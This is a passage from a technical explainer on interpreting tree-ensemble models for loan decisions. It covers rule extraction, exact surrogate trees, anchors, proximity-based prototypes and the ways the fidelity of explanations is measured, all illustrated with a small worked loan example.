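Pruning shortens the second path to "debt over 30%", because dropping the income condition leaves the error at 0. With so few paths we can skip the selection step. The ordering step then produces this list:

1. If debt is over 30%, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is above 40, approve.
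3. Otherwise, if time in the job is 2 years or less, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The list matches the model for all eight kinds of applicant. C's refusal depends on income in tree 1 and time in the job in tree 3, so no single path describes it. The list combines the two conditions because its rules apply in order, and any applicant who reaches the third rule must have low debt and a low income.

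Deng tested the method on a made-up problem with 20 players, in which a team of ten wins if it includes exactly one of players 1 and 2. A forest of 100 trees produced 1,835 different sets of conditions. The method reduced them to two rules and a default prediction that together described the true pattern exactly.

Deng compared the rule lists with ordinary single trees on 20 real datasets. The lists were significantly more accurate on 13 datasets and less accurate on 5, including all three credit datasets. Deng measured accuracy against the true outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show how often the lists agreed with the forests. inTrees doesn't aim directly at agreement either, because its second step also uses the true outcomes.

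### Growing new rules

A third approach trains new trees on the ensemble's predictions and extracts rules from them. Mairhöfer and colleagues used two well-known methods this way, although both were originally designed to make predictions from ordinary data.

SIRUS allows splits only at a few fixed points of each feature, such as its deciles, so that the same path turns up in many trees. It keeps the paths that recur most often and combines them in a weighted sum. RuleFit turns each path into a yes/no variable, adds the original features, and fits a regression with the LASSO, which sets most of the weights to zero. The original RuleFit takes the paths from an existing ensemble, but the software that Mairhöfer and colleagues used can't do this and grows its own trees. "RuleFit rules" reported as an explanation of a forest may therefore come from the forest itself or from a separate set of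 trees.

Weighted rules are also harder to use than an ordered list, in which one rule decides each case. With SIRUS or RuleFit, several rules can apply to one applicant, and the reader has to add up their weights. The ensemble has the same problem on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues point out that the older methods can keep or discard whole rules but can't shorten them. Their method chooses the rules and their depths together, so most rules can be short while a few long ones describe interactions.

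### Why an exact copy can be enormous

A single tree can always reproduce an ensemble exactly. We could attach a copy of tree 2 to every leaf of tree 1 and a copy of tree 3 to every leaf of the result, then label each final leaf with the decision for the total of the three trees' outputs. For the loan model, this gives a tree with 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 leaves and a depth of four splits. The smallest exact tree has four leaves and splits on debt, then income, then time in the job.

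Replacing a forest with a single tree can also make the model much larger. Suppose a forest has 21 trees, each with one yes/no split on a different feature, and the majority decides. The forest has only 42 leaves because it combines the trees' results by counting votes. A single tree that makes the same predictions has to keep testing features until 11 results agree, and it needs a separate leaf for each of the 705,432 ways that can happen.

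Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest exact tree. It divides the space of possible inputs into cells at the ensemble's thresholds and considers every box-shaped region made of neighbouring cells. The depth a region needs is

- 0, if every cell in it receives the same decision
- otherwise 1 + the smallest value, over all possible splits, of the greater of the depths that the two halves need

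The algorithm stores each region's answer so that it never calculates one twice. The loan model has 8 cells and 27 regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given tree is an exact copy is NP-hard.

They tested the algorithm on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, very small by current standards. The forests averaged 51 leaves, while the shallowest exact trees averaged 567 overall and 2,279 for a breast-cancer dataset. Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth reduced the overall average to 227, still more than four times the size of the forests.

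Most of those leaves covered regions with no training cases. When Vidal and colleagues deleted every split that had no training cases on one side, the average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33, and accuracy on new data fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, 16 leaves were as accurate as the whole forest.

The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training case, but the two may differ in the regions that the pruning ignored. This doesn't matter for combinations of features that no one could have, but some of these regions describe uncommon people, and a new applicant may be one of them. Searches for counterfactuals also tend to end up in the ignored regions, so a pruned surrogate is unreliable for checking whether a proposed change would change the forest's prediction.

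### Same decisions, different reasons

Prediction fidelity, or external fidelity, is how closely a surrogate matches an ensemble's decisions. Structural fidelity, or internal fidelity, is how closely it follows the way the ensemble reaches them, for example by using the same features. A surrogate can have one without the other. In the earlier loan example, the payroll record repeats each applicant's income, but the model ignores it. If we replace income with the payroll record in the two rules, they still match all 20 decisions. But if the lender corrected an error in one applicant's payroll record, the rules' decision might change and the model's would not.

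In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) measured both kinds. Their method uses integer programming to pick whole paths from the forest, so that every training case meets the conditions of exactly one chosen path. Among the sets of paths that achieve this, it favors those whose paths make few errors and share many conditions with the rest of the forest.

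Requiring each case to fall under exactly one path makes the result easy to read, but it can rule out a perfect match. In the loan model, the only sets of paths that meet this requirement are the complete trees. Tree 1 wrongly refuses the past applicant with low debt, low income and a long time in the job, and tree 2 wrongly approves the past applicant with C's profile.

Bonasera and Carrizosa compared their method with others on 14 classification datasets, allowing each method at most four rules. The table shows how often the rules disagreed with the forest and what share of the forest's 500 trees contained at least one of the rules' conditions.

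| Method | Disagreement with the forest | Trees sharing a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 10.7% | 35.5% |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 17.8% |
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Node Harvest (weighted, overlapping rules) | 17.9% | 11.2% |

SIRUS matched the forest's decisions best but shared conditions with the fewest trees. Yet it came first on another structural measure, the overlap between the features in its rules and the forest's most important features. One reason may be that SIRUS moves thresholds to fixed points, so it can use the same features as the forest without reproducing any tree's exact condition. Structural fidelity therefore also depends on whether we compare features or exact conditions.

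Mairhöfer and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. For each of their 78 simulated and real datasets, they trained a forest of 500 trees, then applied the 12 methods and an ordinary decision tree. Most of the tree-based surrogates had to keep at least 10% of the training cases in every leaf, so they could have at most ten leaves. inTrees and RuleFit had a similar limit of about nine conditions in total. No limit applied to the "most representative tree", which is the tree in the forest that most resembles the others.

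The classification results matter most for lenders, but they cover only half the methods. The other six, including SIRUS and Node Harvest, were left out because their software handled only numerical outcomes or, as with SIRUS, could handle too few of the classification datasets. The researchers chose not to build a classification version of the linear model. On the 39 real classification datasets, inTrees had the best average rank both for predicting the true outcomes and for agreeing with the forest, even though it assigns outcomes from the data rather than from the forest. Two methods that fit a small tree to the forest's predictions came next on agreement.

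These results are ranks, so they show which method came closest to the forest but not whether it was close enough to rely on. The top-ranked method may also take some work to use. CRAN, the main package library for the statistical language R, removed inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026 because of unresolved technical problems, and Mairhöfer and colleagues had to adapt inTrees to their forests.

The most representative tree followed the forest's use of features most closely, but it was large, with 25 to 76 splits in the simulated classification settings. It also used most of the irrelevant features in the simulations that contained them. This need not be a fault, because individual trees in a forest do split on irrelevant features, and a structurally faithful surrogate will show some of them. inTrees left these features out, so it described the forest less completely but was closer to the true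 relationships in the data.

In the simulation based on Deng's two players, RuleFit agreed with the forest's predictions more than any other method did, but it used features quite differently from the forest. A reader who saw only its agreement score would have had no reason to suspect this difference.

### Anchors: a rule for one applicant

A global surrogate has to cover everybody. An anchor, a method from the inventors of LIME, covers only the case being explained and others like it. It is an if-then rule that the case satisfies and within which the model nearly always gives the same decision. Two numbers describe it:

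- precision = the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions that receive the same decision as the case being explained
- coverage = the share of all cases that meet the conditions

The user sets a minimum precision, often 95%, and the search looks for the rule with the widest coverage that reaches it.

For applicant A, "debt over 30%" is an anchor for refusal with 100% precision and 50% coverage. Applicant C needs a longer rule. The model refused nine of the ten past applicants with incomes of 40 or less, so "income 40 or less" has a precision of 90%, which is too low for an anchor. Adding "2 years or less in the job" raises precision to 100% but cuts coverage to 25%.

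Precision also depends on which cases we count. If we generate artificial applicants with every combination equally likely, as we did for LIME, the precision of "income 40 or less" drops from 90% to 75%. An anchor should therefore come with a description of the cases used to calculate its percentages.

Takemura and Inoue's solver can also produce rules for a single case. It considers only the paths that the case follows, one per tree, so the search is far smaller than for a global explanation. But it chooses only whole paths, so it can't produce C's anchor, which combines a condition from tree 1 with one from tree 3. The three paths that C follows have precisions of 90%, 10% and 60%, so none could replace the anchor. The model is guaranteed to use every rule taken directly from its trees, but there may be no rule among them that explains the decision.

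### Should the rules replace the model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining unreadable models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while any other surrogate is wrong about some people, and its users can't tell which ones. Rudin also argued that for data with meaningful features, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones, so lenders and courts would lose little accuracy by switching.

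The accuracy claim holds for some datasets and not for others. The 16-leaf tree for the FICO data supports it, although the forest it replaced had only ten small trees. The four-leaf tree for household income in the first section counts against it, because that tree accounted for about half as much of the variation as a boosted ensemble did. On all 14 of Takemura and Inoue's datasets, RuleFit's rules were nearly as accurate as the forest or slightly better, but they usually had dozens or hundreds of terms, which takes away most of a surrogate's advantage in readability.

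Even a surrogate that matches every decision may not do everything the model does. The two loan rules don't distinguish a score of 2 from a score of 4. A lender that uses the score only to approve or refuse applicants could replace the model with the rules without changing any decision, but a lender that also uses the score to set interest rates would still need the model.

Another reply is that a surrogate can serve people who cannot replace the model, such as outside auditors. Bonasera and Carrizosa make a related distinction between extracting rules to understand a model, which is judged by fidelity, and extracting them to get a better predictor that people can read, which is judged by accuracy on new cases. A surrogate that corrected the model's mistakes would fail at the first purpose, even though it would be an improvement for the second.

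This distinction only partly answers Rudin's objection. A summary that is right about 95% of decisions can help someone who wants to know the lender's general policy, if it comes with a description of where it fails. But it does not give C an adequate reason, because C is one of the people it is wrong about. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest when a lender uses a global surrogate to explain individual decisions.

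A lender that wants a readable model can use the ensemble to build one. The results of Deng and of Mairhöfer and colleagues suggest that rules taken from a forest, or a tree fitted to its predictions, can predict the true outcomes better than a tree trained on those outcomes directly. Deng's results on three credit datasets showed the opposite, so the lender should compare all three candidates (the ensemble, the extracted rules and a directly trained model) on repayment records that weren't used to build any of them. If the rules do as well as the ensemble, the lender needs some other reason, such as pricing, to keep using the ensemble. Once the lender uses the rules to make decisions, their fidelity to the ensemble no longer matters, and C can check the refusal by reading them.

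## What can similar past cases show about a prediction?

Four of the 20 past applicants shared applicant A's profile of low income, high debt and more than two years in the job. The model refused all four. None of its trees separates them from A, so they show how the model treats applicants like A, but not which features mattered. In a larger model, hardly any two people match in every tree, so the choice of similar cases depends on how we measure similarity.

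### Neighbours, prototypes and criticisms

Nearest neighbours vary by applicant, but every reader sees the same prototypes for a group, such as refused applicants. A criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly, so readers can see from it that the prototypes leave some people out.

A prototype need not be a real person. *RFX-Fuse* (2026) quotes Breiman and Cutler's original method, which finds, for each class, the case with the most members of that class among its nearest neighbours, then takes the median of every feature over those neighbours. These medians can form a combination of values that nobody has. The newer methods described below choose real cases.

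### Why raw distance can pick the wrong neighbours

A earns 35 thousand, has debt of 35% and has been in the job for 4 years. Suppose one past applicant earned 36 thousand, with debt of 30% and 4 years in the job, and another earned 20 thousand, with debt of 60% and 12 years in the job. If we add up the differences, the first is 6 units from A and the second is 48. Yet the model approved the first and treats the second exactly like A. Rescaling the features doesn't solve this, because the model responds to a drop in debt from 31% to 30% but not to one from 60% to 31%.

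Raw distance also counts features that the model ignores. Breiman's proximity, the share of trees in which two cases reach the same leaf, avoids both problems. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016) points out that its neighbourhoods are wider along features that matter little and narrower along those that matter a lot.

The table shows the past applicants who share at least two leaves with A. The other ten share one or none.

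| Profile | Past applicants | Leaves shared with A | Outputs of trees 1, 2, 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt, over 2 years | 4 | 3 | 0, −1, +1 | refuse |
| Low income, high debt, 2 years or less | 4 | 2 | 0, −1, −1 | refuse |
| High income, high debt, over 2 years | 1 | 2 | 0, −1, +1 | refuse |
| Low income, low debt, over 2 years | 1 | 2 | 0, +1, +1 | approve |

The last three groups all have a proximity of 2/3 to A, but their scores are −2, 0 and 2. Basic proximity depends only on whether two people share a leaf in each tree, not on how much the leaves' values differ when they don't. The applicant with a high income and high debt and A reach different leaves of tree 1, but both leaves are worth 0. The approved applicant differs from A only in tree 2, where the gap of 2 points reverses the decision.

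### Weights that reproduce a forest's prediction

If proximities capture what a forest has learned, a vote among past cases, with closer cases counting for more, should reproduce its predictions. Basic proximity fails this test on the training data. Trees in a forest usually grow until each leaf contains only one class, so training cases from different classes never share a leaf in a tree trained on both. This makes the classes look better separated than they are.

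Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, define a measure, RF-GAP, that passes the test. A case is in-bag for a tree if it was in the tree's random training sample and out-of-bag if it wasn't. In the notation of Shaw, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalized Proximity Forest*, which counts repeated draws, the proximity of case j to case i is

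p(i, j) = (1/|Sᵢ|) · Σ_{t in Sᵢ} cⱼ(t) · I(j in Jᵢ(t)) / |Mᵢ(t)|

Sᵢ is the set of trees for which i is out-of-bag, and Jᵢ(t) is the set of in-bag cases in i's leaf of tree t. I is 1 if j is in Jᵢ(t) and 0 otherwise. cⱼ(t) is the number of times the sample for tree t includes j, and |Mᵢ(t)| is the number of in-bag cases in the leaf, counting repeats. Each tree thus divides one unit of weight equally among these cases.

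The proof starts with a single regression tree, which predicts the average outcome of the in-bag cases in the leaf. This average is the sum of their outcomes, each multiplied by its weight. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so averaging the weights first and then multiplying by the outcomes gives the same result. Because case i isn't used to build the trees in Sᵢ, this is the out-of-bag prediction, which is usually used to estimate how a forest performs on new data. For a new applicant, every tree is out-of-bag.

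For classification, the proof assumes that every leaf contains only one class, so a tree's whole unit of weight goes to the class it votes for. If the leaves are mixed, the weights reproduce the predictions of a forest that averages the class shares in its leaves, but not necessarily those of a forest that counts a single vote per tree.

We can check this by treating the three loan trees as a forest, with the past decisions as outcomes and no random sampling. Each of A's leaves holds ten past applicants, so each leaf a past applicant shares with A adds 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30 to that applicant's weight. The approval rates in the three leaves are 10%, 0% and 50%, which average 20%. One approved applicant shares two leaves with A and four share one each, so their weights add up to 2/30 + 4/30, which is also 20%.

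Leaf size affects the weights for B. Only two past applicants share B's leaf in tree 1, so that leaf adds 1/6 to each one's weight. One of them shares two leaves with B and has a total weight of 0.20. The four people with A's profile also share two leaves with B, but those leaves are larger, so each person gets only 0.07. Basic proximity would rank all five equally.

Rhodes and colleagues tested the match on 19 public datasets. On the training data, the error rate of the RF-GAP vote was within 0.8 percentage points of the forest's out-of-bag error on every dataset. On test data, the vote and the forest had identical error rates on 18 datasets and differed by 2.3 points on the other. Rhodes and colleagues attribute the differences to randomly broken ties. With basic proximity, the vote's training error differed from the out-of-bag error by up to 34.7 points. Equal error rates alone don't prove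 that two methods agree on every case, but the theorem establishes that agreement here.

Computing these weights for large datasets has become practical too. Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, show that most published proximities differ only in the weights they give to shared leaves. Their software skips pairs of cases that never share a leaf, and it processed a million cases in under a minute.

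### What a short list leaves out

RF-GAP's weighted vote matches the forest's prediction exactly only when it includes every case. In the forest version of the loan example, A's four closest neighbours carry 40% of the weight, and all were refused. A reader who saw only those four would not guess that the forest gives A a 20% chance of approval. With the ten closest, the weighted approval rate is still 8%. Most of the weight for approval comes from four people with high incomes and low debt, who each share only one leaf with A and would look odd on a list of similar cases.

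*Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Soloviev and colleagues, 2020), an expanded version of the 2016 paper, found that using only one neighbour lost little accuracy. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class. On a diabetes dataset, copying the label of the closest case by forest proximity scored 0.67, against 0.72 for the forest itself. On three other tabular datasets, the result was between 0.03 worse and 0.01 better than the forest's. These scores measure how often the neighbour's label matched the true label, not how often it matched the forest's prediction. A lender that shows a few neighbours could also state their share of the total weight, so that readers know how much of the prediction they account for.

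### Boosted trees need a different similarity

RF-GAP works because each leaf in a random forest outputs an average of past outcomes. A leaf in a boosted model outputs a correction to the earlier trees' prediction, so its output can't be read as an average of the outcomes of the cases in it. Boosted trees also contribute unequally to the prediction, and they are usually shallower, so more cases share each leaf.

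The simplest way to find similar training cases with a boosted tree model is to count the trees in which two cases land in the same leaf. *LeafSim*, a method from datascience.ch, uses shared leaves to let car dealers compare a predicted price with past sales. *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees* (2022) uses the same count and notes that two cases sharing every leaf must get the same prediction. The count is less informative when they share only some leaves, because a late tree that moves the score slightly counts as much as an early tree that moves it a lot.

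Tan and colleagues therefore weight each tree by the variance of its outputs times the square of its step size. In the loan model, the variances are 0.96, 1 and 1, so the weighting changes almost nothing. A's proximity is 0.66 both to the approved applicant with low debt and to the refused applicants with a short time in the job. The method weights whole trees and still does not account for which leaves a pair of applicants reaches.

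*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) represents each applicant as a list of the leaf values that the trees output, which add up to the score. A is (0, −1, +1) and the approved neighbour is (0, +1, +1), so the 2-point gap comes entirely from tree 2. The applicant with B's profile is also (0, −1, +1), at a distance of zero from A. But the trees can give two applicants the same outputs for different reasons. If both applicants cut their debt to 30%, A would score 2 and the other would score 4. Counting shared leaves does distinguish the two, because they are in different leaves of tree 1.

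Another approach asks how much each past outcome contributes to the prediction. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, derive exact weights for boosted models trained with squared error. Before the first tree, the prediction is the overall average, so each of 20 cases has a weight of 1/20. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the applicant's leaf in the first tree holds ten cases, those ten now have a weight of 0.9/20 + 0.1/10 = 0.055 each, and the others have 0.045. Later trees follow the rule

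K_t = K_{t−1} + λ · W_t · (I − K_{t−1})

Row i of K holds the weights for case i, λ is the learning rate, W_t averages over the leaves of tree t, and I is the identity matrix. The bracket represents what the earlier trees left unexplained. Because the rule subtracts weight already assigned, some weights can become negative, and Aumon and colleagues suggest reading them as measures of influence instead of similarity.

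Geertsema and Lu tested the weights by deleting the highest-ranked cases, retraining the model and measuring how far the prediction moved. Their method found the most influential cases on 14 of 20 regression datasets and tied for best on 4 others. However, they prove that the exact decomposition generally fails for classifiers trained with log loss, the usual choice for a yes-or-no decision. *TREX* (2020) covers forest and boosted-tree classifiers, but it attributes the predictions of a simpler stand-in model fitted to the ensemble. A lender with a boosted approval model must therefore choose between a heuristic similarity measure and approximate influence scores.

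### Choosing prototypes step by step

Tan and colleagues look for a small set of real cases, M, that minimises the total distance from every case to the nearest prototype of its own class:

f(M) = Σ_s min d(s, m), taking the minimum over prototypes m of the same class as s

The distance d is 1 minus the proximity. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so their algorithm, SM-A, builds it greedily.

1. Give each class an imaginary prototype at a distance of 1 from everything.
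2. For every real case, calculate how much the total distance would fall if that case became a prototype.
3. Add the case with the largest reduction, whichever class it belongs to.
4. Repeat until there are k prototypes.

The result achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest reduction possible with k prototypes. The algorithm can also give more prototypes to a class that is harder to summarise.

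With the model's decisions as the classes, the total distance for the 20 loan applicants starts at 20. The first prototype is a refused applicant with a low income, high debt and a short time in the job, and it cuts the total to 11.7. The second is an approved applicant with a high income, low debt and a long time in the job, and it cuts the total to 4.3. If we give each past applicant the decision of the nearer prototype, 19 of the 20 match the model's decision. The remaining applicant, who has B's profile, is equally close to both prototypes.

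A third prototype, a refused applicant with A's profile, resolves that tie but creates another. The approved applicant with low income and low debt is now as close to the new prototype as to the approved prototype. Adding prototypes never reduces coverage, but it can make the nearest-prototype decisions worse. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell as they added prototypes.

To find criticisms, Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, calculate for each case

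witness(x) = (average proximity of x to all cases) − (average proximity of x to the prototypes)

A high value means that x resembles the data more than it resembles the prototypes. With the first two loan prototypes, the two past applicants with high incomes and high debt have the highest values (0.37 − 0.33, which gives 0.03 when calculated from the unrounded figures). Adding these applicants is useful because the two prototypes alone could suggest that high earners get approved.

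### How accurate are a few prototypes?

Researchers usually test prototypes by giving each new case the class of its nearest prototype. The table shows the balanced accuracy Tan and colleagues reported for SM-A, with the number of prototypes in brackets.

| Dataset | Forest | Its prototypes | Boosted trees | Their prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.92 | 0.92 (11) | 0.94 | 0.92 (22) |
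| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.77 (4) | 0.69 | 0.69 (12) |
| Reoffending risk scores | 0.56 | 0.57 (15) | 0.55 | 0.57 (4) |
| Heart catheterisation | 0.68 | 0.68 (9) | 0.70 | 0.65 (4) |

A handful of cases were about as accurate as the ensemble on most of these tasks, and people in the same paper's user study predicted a model's output better from prototypes than from Shapley values. But the accuracy scores on these tasks don't measure fidelity either. If a forest and its prototypes each classify 75% of people correctly on a yes-or-no question, their answers could still differ for half of all the people.

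Yampolsky and colleagues found a similar result on German credit data, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The forest scored 0.67. Prototypes chosen with RF-GAP scored 0.68, those chosen with basic proximity 0.64, and those chosen with ordinary straight-line distance 0.55. On blood-alcohol data, basic proximity did slightly better than RF-GAP with the same selection method, and every set of prototypes scored below the forest's 0.98.

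Prototypes can also be much less accurate than the model they explain. *A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) automates the choice of k, stopping when the gains level off. On five of six datasets, its prototypes came within 0.02 of the forest's accuracy. On the Compass data about reoffending, 23 prototypes had an accuracy of 0.32, against 0.66 for the forest. That is worse than guessing at random on a yes-or-no outcome, so a lender should check the accuracy of its prototypes before showing them.

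High accuracy doesn't guarantee that prototypes are typical. Tan and colleagues also tried choosing whichever case most improved accuracy. This method often needed fewer prototypes and scored as high as 0.68 on the reoffending data. On images of the digits 4 and 9, however, it chose cases along the border between the classes. The average distance from a case to its nearest prototype was 0.61, compared with 0.23 for SM-A. Border cases help separate two classes but misrepresent their ordinary members.

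### Which features made the cases similar?

Readers given a list of neighbours have to work out for themselves how the cases are alike. A and the four closest past applicants all have low incomes, high debt and a long time in the job, but their files don't show that the time in the job counted in A's favour. With 50 columns, readers may settle on a similarity that the model never used.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, address this by highlighting features that were important for both cases. One version squares each case's SHAP values and divides them by their total so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the two cases' results for each feature and highlights the features whose product is above average. A's interventional SHAP values are −0.4 for income, −1.4 for debt and +1.0 for time in the job, and the closest neighbours have the same values. The products are 0.003,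 0.39 and 0.10, so only debt is highlighted.

With the conditional value function, A's values are −0.7, −1.1 and +1.0, and time in the job also passes the test. Squaring also removes the sign, so a reader could take the long time in the job as a reason for refusal. The highlighting makes a comparison quicker to read, but it also makes the comparison subject to the disagreements about SHAP.

### What if the past cases were wrong?

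A similar case is only as informative as its recorded outcome. If the lender shows A four people whom the same model refused, A learns only that the model is consistent, which is guaranteed for people who land in the same leaf of every tree. Repayment records would be better evidence, but a lender has none for people it refused. If an earlier loan officer made the decisions, the outcomes may reflect that officer's mistakes or prejudices.

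Cascione, Setzu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* that biased or narrow data can produce unrepresentative cases, and that explanations based on features may work better with such data. Their method builds a readable classifier from comparisons with a few chosen cases. The classifier is therefore its own explanation, but it still relies on good data.

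Neighbours can also help find wrong labels. Tan and colleagues flipped a third of the labels in the digits data and ranked cases by how many of their ten nearest neighbours had the same label. A simulated reviewer then corrected any flipped labels among the cases it inspected. For the same number of inspections, the retrained model was more accurate with this ranking than with a random ranking or one based on the model's error.

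### Showing real people's records

An explanation made of real cases discloses somebody's data. Attacks on other kinds of explanation usually have to infer whether a person was in the training data, but *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) points out that real examples reveal training records directly. Removing names may not be enough if a neighbour or colleague could recognise someone from an unusual income, debt and job history.

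Repeated requests make the problem worse. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes an attack that uses each revealed record to request the next. The attack recovered most of the training data when there were many features. It targeted explanations that return the most influential training cases for models such as logistic regression, not leaf-sharing neighbours. But anyone who can submit invented applications to a lender could try the same approach.

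A fixed set of prototypes exposes the records of only a few people, and the lender could ask them for consent. Breiman and Cutler's medians do not show any one person's complete record, although with very few neighbours they can still reveal individual values. Both options lose the close match that makes a nearest neighbour useful to A. A lender could instead show the full records only to staff who already have access to them, and give applicants a description of the group.

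## How is fidelity measured, and do the methods agree with one another?

SHAP gives applicant A's low income a value of −0.4, LIME gives it −0.85, and a search for counterfactuals shows that raising income alone does not change the classifier's decision. All three results are correct, and they differ because each method makes a different comparison.

Measures of fidelity differ, so no single number can rank all five kinds of explanation. Several also favour whichever method optimises them. Explanations of the same prediction often disagree, but disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

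### What the common measures compare

| Measure | What it compares | Applies to | What does well by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fit (R² or error) | The explanation's predictions and the model's outputs near the case | Local surrogates | LIME, which minimises this error |
| Removal test | The model's output before and after losing the top-ranked features | Anything that ranks features | Depends on the replacement values |
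| Infidelity | Predicted and actual changes in the output | Numerical feature values | Methods fitted to the same kind of change |
| Stability | Explanations of a case and of slightly altered copies | All five kinds | Explanations that hardly vary at all |
| Agreement rate | Decisions from the explanation and from the model | Rules, and prototypes used as a classifier | Surrogates trained on the model's outputs |
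| Validity and distance | The decision after a change, and the size of the change | Counterfactuals | Exact solvers |

Local fit is the most obviously biased measure. In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) used LIME and SHAP to explain one prediction of a 50-tree random forest, with four features in each explanation. Local fit was 0.76 for LIME and 0.38 for SHAP. They note that the measure favours LIME because it captures what LIME optimises. SHAP values aren't a local model, so they had to convert them into one by dividing each value by the feature's distance from its average.

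SHAP did better on prescriptivity, which tests the explanation as a guide to changing the decision. The measure changes the case's feature values to reach the point where the explanation places the boundary between the two decisions, then checks how close the model's output there is to the boundary.

For counterfactuals, *Leaf Values as Coordinates* defines validity as the share of all queries that end in an accepted change. Failed searches count against a method, so it can't score well by answering only the easy cases. The paper also measures how far each changed case is from the nearest accepted cases. For comparison, it reports that real accepted cases are 0.76 to 1.96 standard deviations from their own neighbours.

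Some fidelity measures can't be calculated for every type of explanation. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) built a system that chooses between SHAP, LIME and anchors for each prediction. They couldn't report infidelity for anchors, because a rule has no numerical weights. The agreement rate for rules needs to be reported with other measures, since a longer list of rules can agree with the model more often but be harder to read. *RCProb* (2026), a study of rules extracted from tree ensembles, measures 12 outcomes, including the agreement rate and the numbers of rules and conditions.

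### How the choice of test decides the winner

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing several features at once:

infidelity = average of [ (sum of the changed features' values) − (fall in the model's output) ]²

Applicant A has three features, so there are seven ways to change at least one of them. We can calculate the average error over all seven for LIME at its default width and for interventional SHAP.

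| What replaces the changed features | LIME's error | SHAP's error |
|---|---|---|
| Values on the other side of the model's thresholds | 0.44 | 1.42 |
| Past applicants' values, averaging the model's outputs over all 20 | 1.47 | 0.09 |

LIME and SHAP each do better on one of the two tests. Moving A's time in the job below the threshold lowers the score by 2, which is LIME's value for that feature. Half of past applicants also have more than two years in the job, so replacing A's value with theirs lowers the score by only 1 on average, which is SHAP's value. Sarpong and Commey report that Yeh and colleagues showed the explanation with the lowest infidelity to be a least-squares fit to whatever changes the test uses. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

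Different measures can conflict too. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The last two are removal tests. Sufficiency is how much support for the prediction is lost when only the selected features remain, so a small loss is good. Comprehensiveness is how much is lost when those features are removed, so a large loss is good.

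In the loan model, an explanation can be sufficient without being comprehensive. Suppose a past applicant has a low income, high debt and a short time in the job. High debt alone guarantees refusal, so "debt" is a fully sufficient explanation. But it isn't comprehensive at all, because if we lower the debt, the model still refuses the applicant based on the other two features.

### Why removing features creates unrealistic cases

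A tree needs a value at every split, so removing a feature means replacing its value, often with the average. For a yes/no feature such as home ownership, the average might be 0.4, which no applicant has. A tree that splits at 0.5 treats 0.4 as a "no", so the replacement sends every homeowner down the "no" branch and has no effect on anybody else.

The choice of replacement can determine the result. If we replace A's debt of 35% with 40%, the score doesn't change, but if we replace it with 25%, the score rises by 2. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of explanation methods by removal tests are highly sensitive to this choice. The rankings also vary with the data. The counterfactual-based importance measure proposed in *CID* (2025) clearly scored best on comprehensiveness for diabetes data but tied with LIME for heart data.

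Like SHAP's interventional rule, replacing several features at once can also produce combinations of values that never occur together, so a large change in the output may result only from the strange input. Sarpong and Commey explain that Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this problem. The researcher deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random features.

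ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it tests a retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. If the loan data include the payroll record that duplicates income, retraining without the income column doesn't lower accuracy, because the new model can use the record instead. Income would seem unimportant, although the original model depends on it.

### A removal test that couldn't separate the rankings

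Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran a removal test on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. The dataset had only 253 records. For 30 test cases, they replaced the 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 top-ranked features with averages and calculated

score = 1 − |change in output| / |original output|

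For XGBoost, the score was 0.620 at every level with SHAP's ranking and between 0.620 and 0.622 with LIME's. The output therefore changed by about 38% with either ranking, whether 3 features were removed or 82.

Ralinirina and colleagues blame overconfidence. They argue that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing features changes them by a similar proportion no matter which ones are removed. The scores would also fit a model that relied on a few features that both methods ranked in their top three, in which case both rankings were good. Removing three random features would help separate these explanations. If the output again changed by 38%, the test could not tell a good ranking from a random one for this model. If it barely changed, both rankings had identified features that the model relies on.

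We can learn little about any model from the results for 82 features, because the test replaces almost the whole row however the features are ranked. In these results, SHAP and LIME both scored 0.757 on a random forest.

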